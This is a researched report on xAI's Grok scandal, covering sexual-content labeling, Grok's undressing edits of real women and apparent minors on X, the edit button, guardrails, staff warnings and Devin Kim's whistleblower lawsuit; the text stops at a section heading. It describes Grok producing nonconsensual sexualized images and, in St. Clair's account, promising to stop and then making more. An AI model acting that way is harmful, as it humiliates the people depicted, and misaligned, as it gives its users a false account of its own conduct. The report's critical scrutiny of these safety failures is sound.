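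The U.S. National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received 67,000 reports involving generative AI for 2024. None came from xAI, although OpenAI and Anthropic had filed some, according to Tangermann's *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*. By late 2025 xAI was filing reports, but NCMEC told the company that they lacked details the police could use. In a letter published by Senator Chuck Grassley's office, xAI wrote that by January 10, 2026 it had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with fuller information. Tech Times UK noted that xAI later put its reports for 2026 at more than 73,000 and said they had led to at least 244 arrests. These figures count reports about users, so they don't show what material xAI used in training.

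### Could the labeling have been for safety?

xAI had good reasons to show its workers sexual material even if it wanted Grok to produce none. Somebody has to mark thousands of nudes as nudes before a classifier can block them. xAI also needed classifiers more than an ordinary social network did, because databases of known CSAM miss newly generated pictures. Companies that employ content moderators often have them acknowledge the risks in writing, and asking candidates about explicit material before hiring them is kinder than letting them find out later.

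The waiver, the interview question and the isolation of CSAM all fit this reading. Permission to label AI nudes also fits, if the labels were used for a filter. The teenagers' lawyers claim in the *Class Action Complaint* that xAI used none of the industry's standard safeguards. They exaggerate, because they also cite a system prompt in which xAI directs Grok to avoid creating CSAM.

Other details are much harder to explain as safety work. xAI said it gave the original advice because reviewing sexual material would teach Grok to make it. Managers who dropped the advice therefore had reason to expect that result, unless they also arranged to use the labels only for blocking. None of the former workers described such an arrangement. The manager who spoke to Siddiqui and colleagues said the purpose of the audio work was to engage in sexual conversation. Scripts for workers to read also make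 more sense as material for a voice product than for a filter.

xAI also released products that needed this training. The companions came out in July 2025, and that month an xAI employee advertised on X that Grok Imagine had a spicy mode that "can do nudity." Only after the January 2026 scandal, according to Siddiqui and colleagues, did xAI advertise a set of new safety jobs, one of which involved building models to detect abusive content. It had some detection before then, but a company labeling sexual material mainly to block it would probably have hired for that work sooner.

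The accounts suggest that xAI used sexual material for both purposes and that the reversal of the skip rule mostly served production. The evidence is strongest for audio, where a manager described the aim. For images, it depends more on inference from one worker's account and from what xAI later sold. The Mary Sue reported that Ashley St. Clair, who is suing xAI, went further on the Australian edition of *60 Minutes*, saying that the company's staff were training Grok to undress women better. The waiver she also mentioned is well documented, but the former workers' accounts do not establish that anyone set out to improve that ability.

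Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, faces a similar accusation. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) reports that the Tennessee case now includes the company as a defendant. The plaintiffs allege that it trained an early model on a dataset containing explicit material, later adopted stronger guardrails, and then rolled them back when users complained. If that is right, xAI was not the first company to find that some users resent limits on sexual content.

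In November 2026, xAI called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent," blamed "bad actors" for exploiting its image and video tool, and said it had promptly tightened its protections, as Rankin reported. This defense concerns how users misused Grok, whereas the labeling rules concern what xAI taught it to do.

### The effect on the workers

Some workers found the material hard to bear. One, who quit over the amount of upsetting content, told Business Insider that the job required thick skin and that "even then it doesn't feel good." Tangermann quotes another who said it "actually made me sick" and was shocked by how many people were looking for such things.

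The waiver at least warned xAI's staff about the sexual content, but it did not change what they had to look at. The warning was more useful to new recruits, who could turn the job down, than to existing tutors, who had taken it when the advice was to skip such content. xAI later looked for recruits who had experience with adult content or were willing to label it, which may have spared some people an unpleasant surprise.

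Several tutors also felt that the audio work was eavesdropping, because the people in the recordings did not seem to realize that anyone at xAI might listen. Someone talking dirty to a car probably assumes that no one is listening. Companies routinely use recordings to improve voice products, but few recordings are as private as these, and the tutors felt guilty about intruding even though xAI had assigned them the work.

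In September 2025, the month Business Insider published its report, xAI laid off 500 workers, including senior people in charge of labeling. The new head of the department that trained Grok was a college student who had finished high school in 2023.

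## How did Grok come to undress real people on X?

The image generator that xAI added to Grok in August 2024 worked from written descriptions. It could draw a film star because its training data included pictures of famous people from the internet, but it couldn't draw a true likeness of a user's classmate or former girlfriend. Only the user saw the picture, unless they posted it.

In March 2025 Grok began editing photographs that users uploaded. One photo gave the model a person's face, build and surroundings, so the person no longer had to be famous. According to Leaked System Prompts' *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025), an unofficial copy of Grok's instructions from April 23, xAI told Grok to confirm with the user before generating a new image but to edit images "if instructed," and neither instruction concerns the person in the photograph.

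During 2025 X also let users tag Grok's account and get a public answer, according to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos*. Because Grok could edit photos, a stranger could have it alter a woman's picture underneath her own post, where her followers would see the result.

### The first requests, May and June 2025

Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, noticed users doing this. Maiberg (2025) reported the discovery for 404 Media on May 6 in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X*. Newcombe wrote in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* that Grok rejected requests for complete nudity but produced pictures of the women in lingerie or bikinis. Grok usually posted the pictures in the thread but occasionally linked to a separate chat instead. Only dozens of users seemed to be making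 such requests, and the practice appeared to have caught on first in Kenya.

Grok therefore had a guardrail against full nudity in May that worked at least some of the time. But it did not cover bikinis and underwear, which many of the January pictures showed.

After 404 Media's report, Grok began answering such requests with "I can't help with that," according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. Someone at xAI had presumably changed an instruction or a filter, which suggests that the company could restrict these edits quickly when it wanted to. But the fix either did not last or did not cover enough. In June, an X user had Grok alter a photo that a Glamour journalist had posted, adding what looked like semen to her face, according to *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp*, a consumer protection complaint the city filed in March 2026. The post about Grok's edits that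 drew more than 27 million views also dates from June, but it is unclear whether it concerned the same woman.

Grok's apologies did not show that xAI had fixed the problem. When the South African activist Phumzile Van Damme challenged it in May, Grok wrote of a "gap in our safeguards" and promised clearer rules on consent. But a chatbot generates an apology the same way it generates any other reply, and doing so doesn't change its settings. Ashley St. Clair had a similar experience in January. She told CBS, in a clip included in a PBS report by Landers, Cuevas and Craig, that Grok confirmed she did not consent and said it would stop making the images, then made more. To keep such a promise, xAI would have needed a way to record who had objected and check new requests against that record.

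### Grok Imagine and spicy mode

xAI released Grok Imagine on August 4, 2025 and made it free to everyone about three days later, according to the City of Baltimore. Users of the Grok app could describe a picture, upload one, or turn either kind into a video of 6 to 15 seconds with generated sound. The result appeared on the user's own screen. Fewer people saw it than saw a reply on X, but the person it showed might never learn that it existed. The City cites a WIRED investigation that found pictures and videos made in the app or on Grok's website to be far more explicit than those on X.

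Spicy mode made the output sexual even if the user described nothing sexual. The day after the launch, a reporter for The Verge found that Grok Imagine produced topless videos of Taylor Swift without being asked to undress her. The reporter had only chosen a setting that xAI advertised, and had not used the "adversarial hacking" of prompts that Musk suggested in January might sometimes cause Grok to do something unexpected.

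Grok Imagine generally accepted requests for real people and celebrities, though some additional restrictions appeared to apply, according to PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025). xAI's acceptable use policy, in effect since January 2, 2025, was stricter and banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualization of children. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) noted that Grok's pictures of minors in minimal clothing apparently broke that policy. Such a policy doesn't prevent banned images unless the company also builds the restrictions into the product.

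The City of Baltimore also accuses the companies of assuring people that spicy mode would not accept photos of real people. Its source is a page on grok-imagine.art, a site that does not appear to belong to xAI, so the acceptable use policy is much better evidence of what the company promised.

In January 2026 Musk described a narrower rule. He said that with adult settings on in the United States, Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans," as in an R-rated film. To enforce this rule, xAI needed software that could reliably tell imaginary people from real ones and adults from children.

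### The December edit button

Around December 24, 2025, X added a button that let users edit anybody's pictures with Grok. It came to the phone app first and had reached the website by December 26, when Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025) appeared. Users could change the background, add objects or remake the whole image, and X posted the results as replies, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Another button turned a photo into a short video.

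The owner of a picture could not opt out and got no notice when someone edited it. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) explained that some users suggested uploading pictures as GIFs, which did not show the edit button, but that this reduced their quality. Artists found that Nightshade and Glaze, programs that alter a picture to spoil it as training data, did not protect their work from editing. These programs interfere with what a model learns from many pictures, but the edit button only needed the model to alter a single picture.

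Artists were the first to complain, mostly about their work. But one user warned that the button put "every Twitter user at risk," and on December 25 PiunikaWeb raised the prospect of deepfakes of people's children. According to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026), a deluge of complaints about undressed women and children soon followed. Outsiders therefore saw the danger within about a day of the release, a week before Musk joined in with a picture of himself in a bikini.

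X users had been getting image edits from Grok since at least May, and Grok Imagine had been free since August. In December, X put the editing tool on the pictures themselves, so people who had never thought of asking Grok for an edit saw an invitation to make one. Accounts of the scandal often describe December instead as the moment when everyone gained access to these tools. Virginia's lawsuit dates the rollout of image generation and editing "to all users" to that month, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), and Siddiqui and colleagues give a similar account.

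The City of Baltimore instead dates the surge in such images to Grok 4.1, a model that xAI released on November 17. The city's complaint gives no image counts for November, and the timing of the public complaints better fits the release of the edit button.

### Why the pictures spread so fast

Other software could undress people before Grok did. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) traces AI-made nonconsensual intimate images back to 2017, when Reddit users put the faces of famous women on nude bodies. Two years later, an undressing app called DeepNude had more than 95,000 active users. Thirty-four such services drew over 24 million visitors in September 2023. WIRED found that people had also used general chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, to replace women's clothes with bikinis in images.

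But these tools usually only created the image. A user had to find an undressing app, save a photo, upload it and often pay. To humiliate the woman publicly, they then had to post the result from an account that the platform might suspend. Ding and colleagues call these stages creation and distribution, and different companies typically handle them. On X, Grok did both in a single reply. When the edit button appeared, 80 Level's *Twitter/X Now Lets Anyone AI-Edit Your Images, And There's No Opting Out* (2025) noted that people could always have downloaded a picture and altered it elsewhere, but now it took one click.

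Because Grok could edit uploaded photos, almost anyone could become a target. Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher, told Landers and colleagues that this included people without an X account, since others could post pictures of them or their children. Building the tool into X put it in front of millions of people who would not have gone looking for an undressing app. Many probably knew such apps were disreputable, but a button from X itself did not carry that stigma.

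Grok replied publicly, so other users could see the pictures it made. Lawfare described how users had Grok post sexualized images in the replies of women they wanted to harass, so that each notification was a new instance of harassment. The public replies also showed everyone who saw them that such requests worked and how to phrase them.

This kind of imitation can make a trend grow quickly. If each public edit prompts an average of 1.2 further requests, one request leads to about six in the tenth round of copying. If each edit prompts only 0.8, that number falls to about 0.1 and the trend dies out. Nobody has measured the real figure for Grok, but a private app is unlikely to start such a chain because hardly anyone sees what its users make.

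These effects multiply. If ten times as many people can use a tool and each picture gets a hundred times as many viewers, total views rise a thousandfold even if the model stays the same. Grok's image tool was also free at first, and the City of Baltimore says it could produce up to four pictures from a text request in three to five seconds.

David Thiel, the former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, similarly told Siddiqui and colleagues that merging the editing tools into X had let sexual images spread at unprecedented speed and scale. He said Grok was "just completely unlike" other image-altering services. A New York Times analysis in the U.S. House of Representatives hearing record supports him, finding that the burst of images within days exceeded the collections of sexualized deepfakes on other websites.

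Thiel's claim is strongest as a statement about how the pictures spread, because no undressing app published its output beneath the victims' own posts on a large social network. Those apps deliver their results privately, so nobody knows how many images their millions of visitors make. Together they may have produced more than Grok did that week.

X had its own rules against such pictures. Linda Yaccarino, then its chief executive, told the US Senate in written testimony in January 2024 that X banned images that digitally put someone's face on another person's nude body. Rules like this are written for cases where a user posts the picture and the platform can then remove it and punish the user. But when Grok replied to a request, the company's own account posted the picture. 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) placed Grok's January images in a years-long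 history of rampant abuse on the platform, so X had had plenty of time to learn how some of its users would behave.

### How often did Grok comply?

The best-known figure, about 90 percent, is an estimate that the worker on Grok's image generator gave Siddiqui and colleagues. The worker was unusually well placed to make it, because people who labeled images could see requests that never appeared on X and that outsiders could not see. The estimate also fits the reports from May, when Grok refused requests for full nudity but readily produced images of people in underwear and bikinis.

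The estimate is a weak measurement, though, because it was made from memory, has no published count behind it, and covers a period in which xAI changed Grok's guardrails at least once. It is also unclear what counted as compliance. If a user asked for a picture of someone naked and Grok showed them in a bikini, one person might call that compliance and another a partial refusal.

The way xAI chose items for its labelers could distort the figure even more. Suppose users made 1,000 undressing requests and Grok fulfilled 600 of them. A company that wants to improve its pictures might send all 600 to its labelers, but only one in six of the 400 refusals, because a refusal contains no picture to check. The labelers would then see 600 successes and about 67 refusals, and would report that Grok complied 90 percent of the time, when the true rate was 60 percent. Nobody outside xAI knows how it chose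 the items, so this may not have happened. The bias could also run the other way if xAI sent a larger share of the failures.

The estimate is good evidence that Grok routinely complied with these requests and that people inside xAI could see this months before December. It is not a sound basis for calculating how many requests Grok received or refused in January. xAI could determine those numbers from its own logs.

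### The published instructions

Virginia's lawsuit quotes two passages from the system prompts xAI published for Grok. In one, xAI told Grok to "assume good intent." In the other, which Salvaggio criticized, xAI told Grok that "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily mean underage. Virginia also argues that the instructions placed minimal restrictions on sexual content.

There is a reasonable case for both passages. People often call adult women girls, and someone aged 18 or 19 is both a teenager and an adult. A chatbot that treats ambiguous requests as malicious will refuse to answer a nurse's question about sexual health or help a novelist write a murder scene. xAI had also told Grok not to create CSAM, so the passages did not permit it.

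These instructions are a poor fit for pictures, however. When Grok edits a photo of a real woman, she may not have agreed to it, even if the person asking means well. The line about ages is risky because it removes a warning sign without replacing it. If a request for a sexual picture uses the word "teenage," Grok could refuse because the age is uncertain, but the instruction pushes it to assume the person is an adult and go ahead. If that assumption is wrong, Grok may produce CSAM.

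The age line probably mattered less on X than for pictures made entirely from text. A user who replied to a photo did not need to describe the person in it. If that person was a child, a filter on the words "teenage" and "girl" would have missed the request.

It is harder to say when Grok began using this wording. xAI posts its prompts in a public repository, but it is not a reliable record of what Grok was using on a given day. Simon Willison, a software developer, pointed out in July 2025 that xAI updated the repository by hand. A line that xAI had just blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts did not appear in the repository's history. The date on a published prompt therefore shows when xAI released the text, but Grok may have been using a different version at the time.

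xAI's broader policy on refusals is easier to date, and it set a similar threshold. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November 17, says the company focused on refusing requests with "a clear intent to violate the law," without refusing too many sensitive or controversial ones. In a safety framework dated December 31, the day Musk posted his bikini picture, xAI (2025) described its most basic safeguard in narrower terms. It trained and instructed its models to decline requests that showed clear intent to commit crimes posing a risk of severe harm to others. It reserved heightened safeguards for dangers such as large-scale violence and weapons of mass destruction.

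Under that policy, a request to put a stranger in a bikini could easily pass. It may not be a crime where the user lives, users seldom state a criminal purpose, and the harm to one woman may not look severe compared with that of a biological weapon. Musk likewise said in January that Grok's operating principle was to obey the laws of any given country or state. A model that follows this principle can still produce images that humiliate many people, especially where the law does not yet cover AI-made pictures.

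### Why hash matching missed the images

Social networks usually look for CSAM by hash matching. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing a single pixel completely changes an ordinary hash, so anyone could evade detection by cropping the picture. Platforms therefore use perceptual hashes, which describe an image's general pattern of light and dark and stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses it.

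A simple perceptual hash might have 64 bits, each a 0 or a 1. The platform compares the hash of a new upload with those of known illegal images and counts how many bits differ. If it treats eight or fewer differences as a match, it will recognize a resized copy that differs in three bits. Two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32 bits on average. If their bits were random, the chance of a false match would be about one in 3.6 billion. The method is quick and accurate, so moderators don't have to look at every upload.

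Hash matching cannot recognize a picture that Grok has just made, because the picture is not yet in the database. The original is not there either if it was an ordinary beach photo that a child's parent posted. Once someone reports the edited picture, its hash can help stop further copies, but it does not stop the next edit, which may have a different pose or background.

A classifier can check new pictures, but it makes more mistakes than hash matching, particularly about age. It can also miss bikini edits, because the finished picture may look just like a holiday photo that the woman chose to post, with no sign that she was wearing a coat in the original.

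xAI was in a much better position than a network that only receives finished pictures. Its systems had the original photo, the user's request and the result. They could have checked whether the photo showed a real person and whether the edit removed clothing, without having to guess from the result alone. The gap in hash matching explains why X's older system missed the images. It does not explain why xAI released the editing tools without an effective check of their own.

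### Which safeguards were available?

None of the methods that could have reduced the harm was new in December 2025. xAI already used several of them in some form.

| Safeguard | Position at the time of the December release |
|---|---|
| Refusals | Grok had refused full nudity on X in May, and for a time refused other undressing requests |
| Input filter | xAI had announced a new and "more robust" filter model with Grok 4.1 |
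| Output filter | X could detect explicit images and hid some behind a click |
| Hash matching | Suited to known CSAM, but not to new images |
| Limits on editing photos of real people | Some restrictions applied in Grok Imagine, but bikini edits still went through on X |
| Consent of the photo's owner | No opt-out from the edit button and no notice of an edit |
| Private results | Usual in the Grok app, but Grok's replies on X were public |
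| Limited access | Anyone with an X account could use the tools |

Some of these measures are hard to do well. Ding and colleagues note that models can generate CSAM even after developers have filtered their training data. Pfefferkorn told Landers and colleagues that effective safeguards are hard to build even for a company acting in good faith, because users find creative ways around them. An input filter also covers only what the company wants it to block.

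The product decisions were much easier because they didn't require better AI. X could have limited the edit button to a user's own pictures, asked the owner for permission, or shown the result only to the person who requested it. Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now* (2026) reported that in April 2026 X put a Grok-powered photo editor in the window where people write their own posts. Any of the three restrictions would have stopped Grok from publishing the edited image beneath the woman's post. People could still have saved a photo and uploaded it to the Grok app, because, as Ding and colleagues point out, several apps and sites can give access to the same model.

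Other companies' practice shows that stricter limits were feasible. David Evan Harris, who left Meta's responsible AI work in 2023 and now teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, told Siddiqui and colleagues that most companies at first shied away from realistic images of real people. He said companies across the industry were now lowering those guardrails as they tried to prove they were gaining users. So xAI was moving in the same direction as some of its rivals, but it went further and attached the tool to a social network.

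US law gives AI companies one real excuse for not testing whether their models will produce CSAM. Developers look for weaknesses by red-teaming, which means attacking their own model as a malicious user would. Pfefferkorn explained that the law makes no exception for research or testing when the output may be illegal imagery, so a tester who checks for CSAM risks prosecution. She has argued for legal protection for people who do this in good faith. But the excuse does not cover clothed photos of adults, and xAI's staff could legally have tested the edit button on pictures of themselves before releasing it to everyone on X.

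## What did staff warn about, and how did managers respond?

Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, about possibly illegal sexual images of children and celebrities. As the teams had feared, Grok later made sexual images of celebrities and of people who appeared to be children.

The Post's reporters give no dates for the warnings, quote none of the messages and name none of the managers. Staff may have started warning in the spring of 2025, when users first had Grok undress women, or only when X was about to add the edit button in December. The warnings may have reached executives who could have stopped a release, or only the staff's own bosses. The Post obtained internal documents, but it describes only the waiver and the companions' instructions.

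X employees seem to have raised concerns about Grok's image generator before the edit button launched. In *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, a CNN article from early January 2026, Gold wrote that The Information had already reported employees' fear that the generator "could lead to the spread of illegal or otherwise harmful images." That report appears to date from November, a month before the edit button. A source also told Gold that staff consistently raised concerns about Grok's inappropriate content, including with Musk.

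Siddiqui and colleagues' claim that managers ignored the warnings is harder to establish, because nobody has described what any manager said in reply. One manager might have decided that the feature was worth the risk, while another might have had no authority over Grok and told nobody about the warning. Either response would look to the employee like being ignored. X released the edit button with no way to opt out, and made the results public, so the warnings clearly did not change the product much. But given how Musk's companies divided responsibility for safety, some warnings probably never reached anyone who could act on them.

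### Who was responsible for safety

X's safety teams looked for illegal content, spam and influence campaigns on the social network, and could remove posts or suspend accounts. They did not build Grok and could not change how it answered. Sources at both companies told Gold that the teams also had little or no oversight of what Grok posted publicly. They therefore seem to have had less control over Grok's account than over an ordinary user's.

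Wayt reported in *The Twins Pushing Elon Musk’s Plans to Replace X Staff With Grok*, for The Information, that X had laid off half of the engineers who built and ran its systems against such abuse. The team had already shrunk from more than 100 people to fewer than 20, so the layoffs left fewer than ten. One of Gold's sources also doubted that xAI was still checking for CSAM with tools from Thorn and Hive, two outside suppliers. Thorn said it no longer worked directly with X, but that does not settle what xAI was using for Grok. Hive did not answer.

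xAI's own AI safety team worked on a different problem. Its job was to prevent major harms, such as a user building a cyberweapon with Grok's help. According to two people who spoke to Siddiqui and colleagues, it had just two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams. Devin Kim, an engineer who joined the team that summer, later testified that three of xAI's 200 technical employees worked on safety training, as reported in BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. That is 1.5 percent. His figure matches the Post's, though the match means less if he was one of its unnamed sources. Even a much larger team might have missed the bikini edits if it was looking only for catastrophes.

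A few senior people at xAI had jobs closer to the problem. Vincent Stark was head of product safety. Norman Mu led the team for reasoning and post-training safety. Post-training is the stage at which a company shapes a model's behavior through labeling and similar methods. Alex Chen led the post-training work on Grok's personality and behavior. Gold says all three worked on xAI's small safety team, but Siddiqui and colleagues seem to count them separately from it. The number of people at xAI with some responsibility for safety may therefore have been a little higher than three, depending on who is included.

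### How a warning could get lost

If an employee on X's safety team saw Grok put a stranger in transparent underwear in June 2025, X could take the picture down, but only xAI could stop Grok from making more. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's safety teams had difficulty working out which xAI team to contact. The AI safety team sounded like the right one, but it had a handful of members at most and focused mainly on other dangers. Stark's product safety group was probably a better contact, but X's employees may not have known it existed.

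The March 2025 merger put X and xAI under one owner but did not give X's safety staff a clear contact at xAI. This failure is common in newly merged companies and can happen without anyone wanting the warnings to disappear. It is still a poor excuse for the people at the top, because Musk controlled both businesses and could easily have given X's staff a contact.

Outside complaints sometimes got a quicker response. On January 1, 2026, an X user called it "wildly irresponsible" to offer the bikini feature without properly preventing it from working on children. An xAI employee thanked the user and said the team was looking into tightening the guardrails. The previous May, Grok had begun refusing undressing requests after 404 Media's report. Public embarrassment seems to have prompted xAI to act faster than its colleagues at X could, although any fixes that staff obtained privately would be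 much less visible.

### The December departures

Stark, Mu and Chen all announced on X that they were leaving xAI. Siddiqui and colleagues date the three departures they describe to early December 2025, about three weeks before X released the edit button. According to Intelligibberish's blog post *When AI Safety Teams Quit*, none of the three gave a reason. The post is a weak source on its own, but neither Gold nor Siddiqui and colleagues report a reason.

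The three departures may have been a protest, or the reasons may have been unrelated. Gold places the announcements around the time of a meeting at which, according to one source, Musk was unhappy about restrictions on Grok Imagine, but senior people had been leaving other parts of xAI for months. Product safety, safety training and model behavior each lost a leader shortly before xAI's riskiest image release, and it is not publicly known who took over their work.

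A former employee who left early in 2026 told The Verge, in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, that xAI had let its safety team go, that little review of the models remained beyond basic filters for things like CSAM, and that safety was "a dead org." He partly blamed the loss of the team for Grok's turn toward sexual content. That explanation doesn't fit the dates well, since xAI released Ani in July 2025 and spicy mode in August, before the senior departures in December. The losses could still have made the later image releases worse.

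Another former employee went further, saying there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company," according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. This is better read as a judgment that safety had little influence than as literally true, because the first source himself mentioned filters. The Verge also noted that the new organization chart Musk shared in February did not mention a safety team. Musk had divided xAI into four areas, including one for image and video generation, and safety staff may have been working in any of them.

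### Devin Kim's warnings

Devin Kim has given the most detailed public account of warning xAI's managers. He had worked at Amazon and at Scale AI, a supplier of training data, where he led a project that helped OpenAI's systems detect violent and pornographic material. He joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and at first reported directly to Musk. He built Starfleet Academy, the platform AI tutors used for labeling. In December 2024 xAI promoted him to lead its research tools, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder.

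Kim describes his warnings in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), the lawsuit he filed on June 9 through the law firm Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight. The complaint repeatedly mentions Dan Hendrycks, who was xAI's safety adviser.

| When | What Kim raised | Who heard it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Too few resources for safety, after the release of Grok's image generation model | Hendrycks and Ba |
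| January 2025 | The risk that Grok would help users make bombs or bioweapons | Hendrycks and, at some point, Ba |
| From June 2025 | Political bias and unequal treatment of racial groups | Ba |
| July 2025 | Bombs and bioweapons again, with a proposal for stronger tests and refusal training | Keiran Paster, who led a research team |
| August 2025 | A written report on discrimination | The legal department, Ba, co-founder Guodong Zhang and safety team member Alex Pan |
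| September 12, 2025 | Progress of the safety project | Musk |

Only the December 2024 complaint came near the subject of images, and Kim says it was about resources. His lawyers argue that Grok's sexual deepfakes later proved him right, but they do not say he predicted them. His account is therefore useful evidence of how xAI treated people who raised safety concerns, but it does not show that anyone warned about undressing.

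According to the complaint, Ba wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible and responded to Kim by saying that "AI safety is useless" and that "AI will kill us all anyway." When Kim said Grok might help someone develop anthrax, Ba indicated that it was not a concern. In July 2025, Ba also resisted adding guardrails to Grok 4. On July 8, the day before its release, Grok began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler." Kim then moved to the safety team full-time.

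Kim planned to present his findings on bias to xAI's leaders in the week of September 15. On the evening of September 15, Ba took him to an interview room, said the safety project was "not working out" and told him they should part ways. Kim phoned Hendrycks, who objected that there was no basis for firing him. Ba had Kim end the call, confirmed the firing and left. Someone from human resources took Kim's laptop and walked him out. Later that evening, Kim wrote to Musk asking for his job back, but Musk did not answer. Kim adds that most of the safety team left xAI after his dismissal.

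### Did Musk want safety testing?

Kim's lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight write that Musk "expected xAI to follow the law and implement appropriate safety testing and processes." They blame Ba for disobeying him and cite two incidents. In August 2025, they say, Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid testing that EU law required, and Musk had to intervene. At the meeting on September 12, they say, Musk told Kim that he had asked Ba to name a single rubric xAI used to evaluate its models, and that Ba could not.

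The story about the coding model has some independent support. The Information reported in 2025 that xAI had published a safety policy in August and soon violated it by releasing Grok Code Fast 1. AI Lab Watch, a group that monitors AI companies' safety practices, had noticed the violation first, and its head, Zach Stein-Perlman, accused xAI of trying to break the policy "quietly." This confirms that something went wrong with the release, but not that Ba misled anyone or broke EU law.

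The favorable picture of Musk should be treated with some caution. Kim's lawyers do not quote the directives that Ba supposedly ignored, and blaming Ba helps their case by presenting Kim as a loyal employee who told Musk that a manager was breaking his rules. They also say that Musk wanted models that rejected anything he saw as "woke," and that xAI's clumsy attempt to correct Grok's supposed bias produced the Hitler episode. Kim told Musk about the project in person three days before Ba fired him, and Musk then did not reply to Kim's message.

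Former employees elsewhere describe Musk as hostile to guardrails, which seems to contradict Kim, but the accounts may be about different things. A person can want tests for bioweapons and still think that a chatbot should be free to talk about sex. Kim's complaint is decent evidence of what Kim believed Musk wanted on discrimination and weapons, but very weak evidence of what Musk wanted for Ani or Grok Imagine.

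### The lawsuit and the City Council hearing

Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in Santa Clara County Superior Court in California three days before SpaceX went public. He makes five claims, including retaliation and wrongful dismissal, and seeks unspecified damages. His retaliation claim depends on whether he had reasonable cause to believe he was reporting legal violations, and whether Ba fired him for it. A jury could therefore decide the case without ruling on whether Grok was safe. Kim also alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting, so the company may have had a financial motive too, and Kim has a financial stake in the case.

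Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) noted that no court had yet tested the allegations, and the reports on Kim's later testimony mention no ruling. By the time of that testimony, Kim had become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks co-founded. That connection is a reason to want evidence about what happened on September 15 from someone other than Kim and Hendrycks.

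Kim repeated parts of his story to New York's City Council in October 2026. The council had planned a hearing on AI safety for October 5. Stan reported in *'These firms owe it to the public'* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to appear under oath, but the council had to subpoena Musk's company. The Riverdale Press reported in *'Unable to produce answers to basic questions'* (2026) that the company missed the hearing despite the subpoena and testified at a second one on October 16.

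There, Kim said he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons, and that his boss had dismissed safety as useless. Kang (2026) writes in *xAI Safety* that Kim also accused the company of pressing him to bypass safety features, which he had not alleged in the complaint. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, the company's senior manager of global government affairs, testified that she was unaware of Kim's firing and allegations. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, told reporters afterward that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying under oath.

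Castillo Madrid's answer was surprising, since the lawsuit was four months old and Reuters had covered it. That doesn't make it perjury, and Kang reports no evidence that she knew of the suit, but she was at least a poor choice of witness for a hearing on safety. When Menin said she had used Grok to make a sexualized image of herself within seconds and asked how that was possible, Castillo Madrid said only that the safety team could look into it. Earlier in October, Menin had introduced a bill that would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties recovered from AI companies that break the law.

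### What xAI's safety framework covered

xAI's formal rules did cover Kim's main worries. Its safety framework, last updated on December 30, 2025, concentrates on the risks of malicious use and loss of control. Malicious use mainly covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and large-scale violence. Loss of control means an AI system escapes its developers' control or acts against human interests. xAI wrote that it filters conversations for dangerous biology and chemistry and trains its models to refuse harmful requests. These measures resemble what Kim says he asked for in July, though it is unknown whether his warnings influenced them.

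The framework does not mention sexual images, NCII or CSAM. xAI designed it to comply with a California law that defines a "catastrophic risk" roughly as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Grok could humiliate thousands of women one at a time without coming near that threshold. But the law did not prevent xAI from covering other risks, and xAI wrote that its framework was not limited to catastrophic ones.

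Under its framework, xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test. The limit for dishonesty was looser, requiring a model to lie in fewer than half of the cases on a test that pressured it to do so. The framework set no limit for undressing people.

xAI also promised to watch how Grok behaved in public. It described Grok's presence on X as a way to observe risks and respond quickly, and listed public comments on X among the signs that could alert it to a critical incident. By the time of the December update, Grok's edits of women's photographs had been appearing on X for more than seven months. xAI's monitoring was aimed at the risks the framework covered, so it could easily have seen the edits without treating them as an incident.

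The same gap limited the framework's protection for staff. Employees could anonymously report that xAI was not following the framework, and xAI promised to protect them from retaliation. But someone who reported that Grok was undressing women would have had trouble naming a rule xAI had broken.

xAI did not always follow its process even for the risks it took seriously. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described for Fortune how the company had launched its most important model of that summer without publishing one.

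### How did managers weigh growth against risk?

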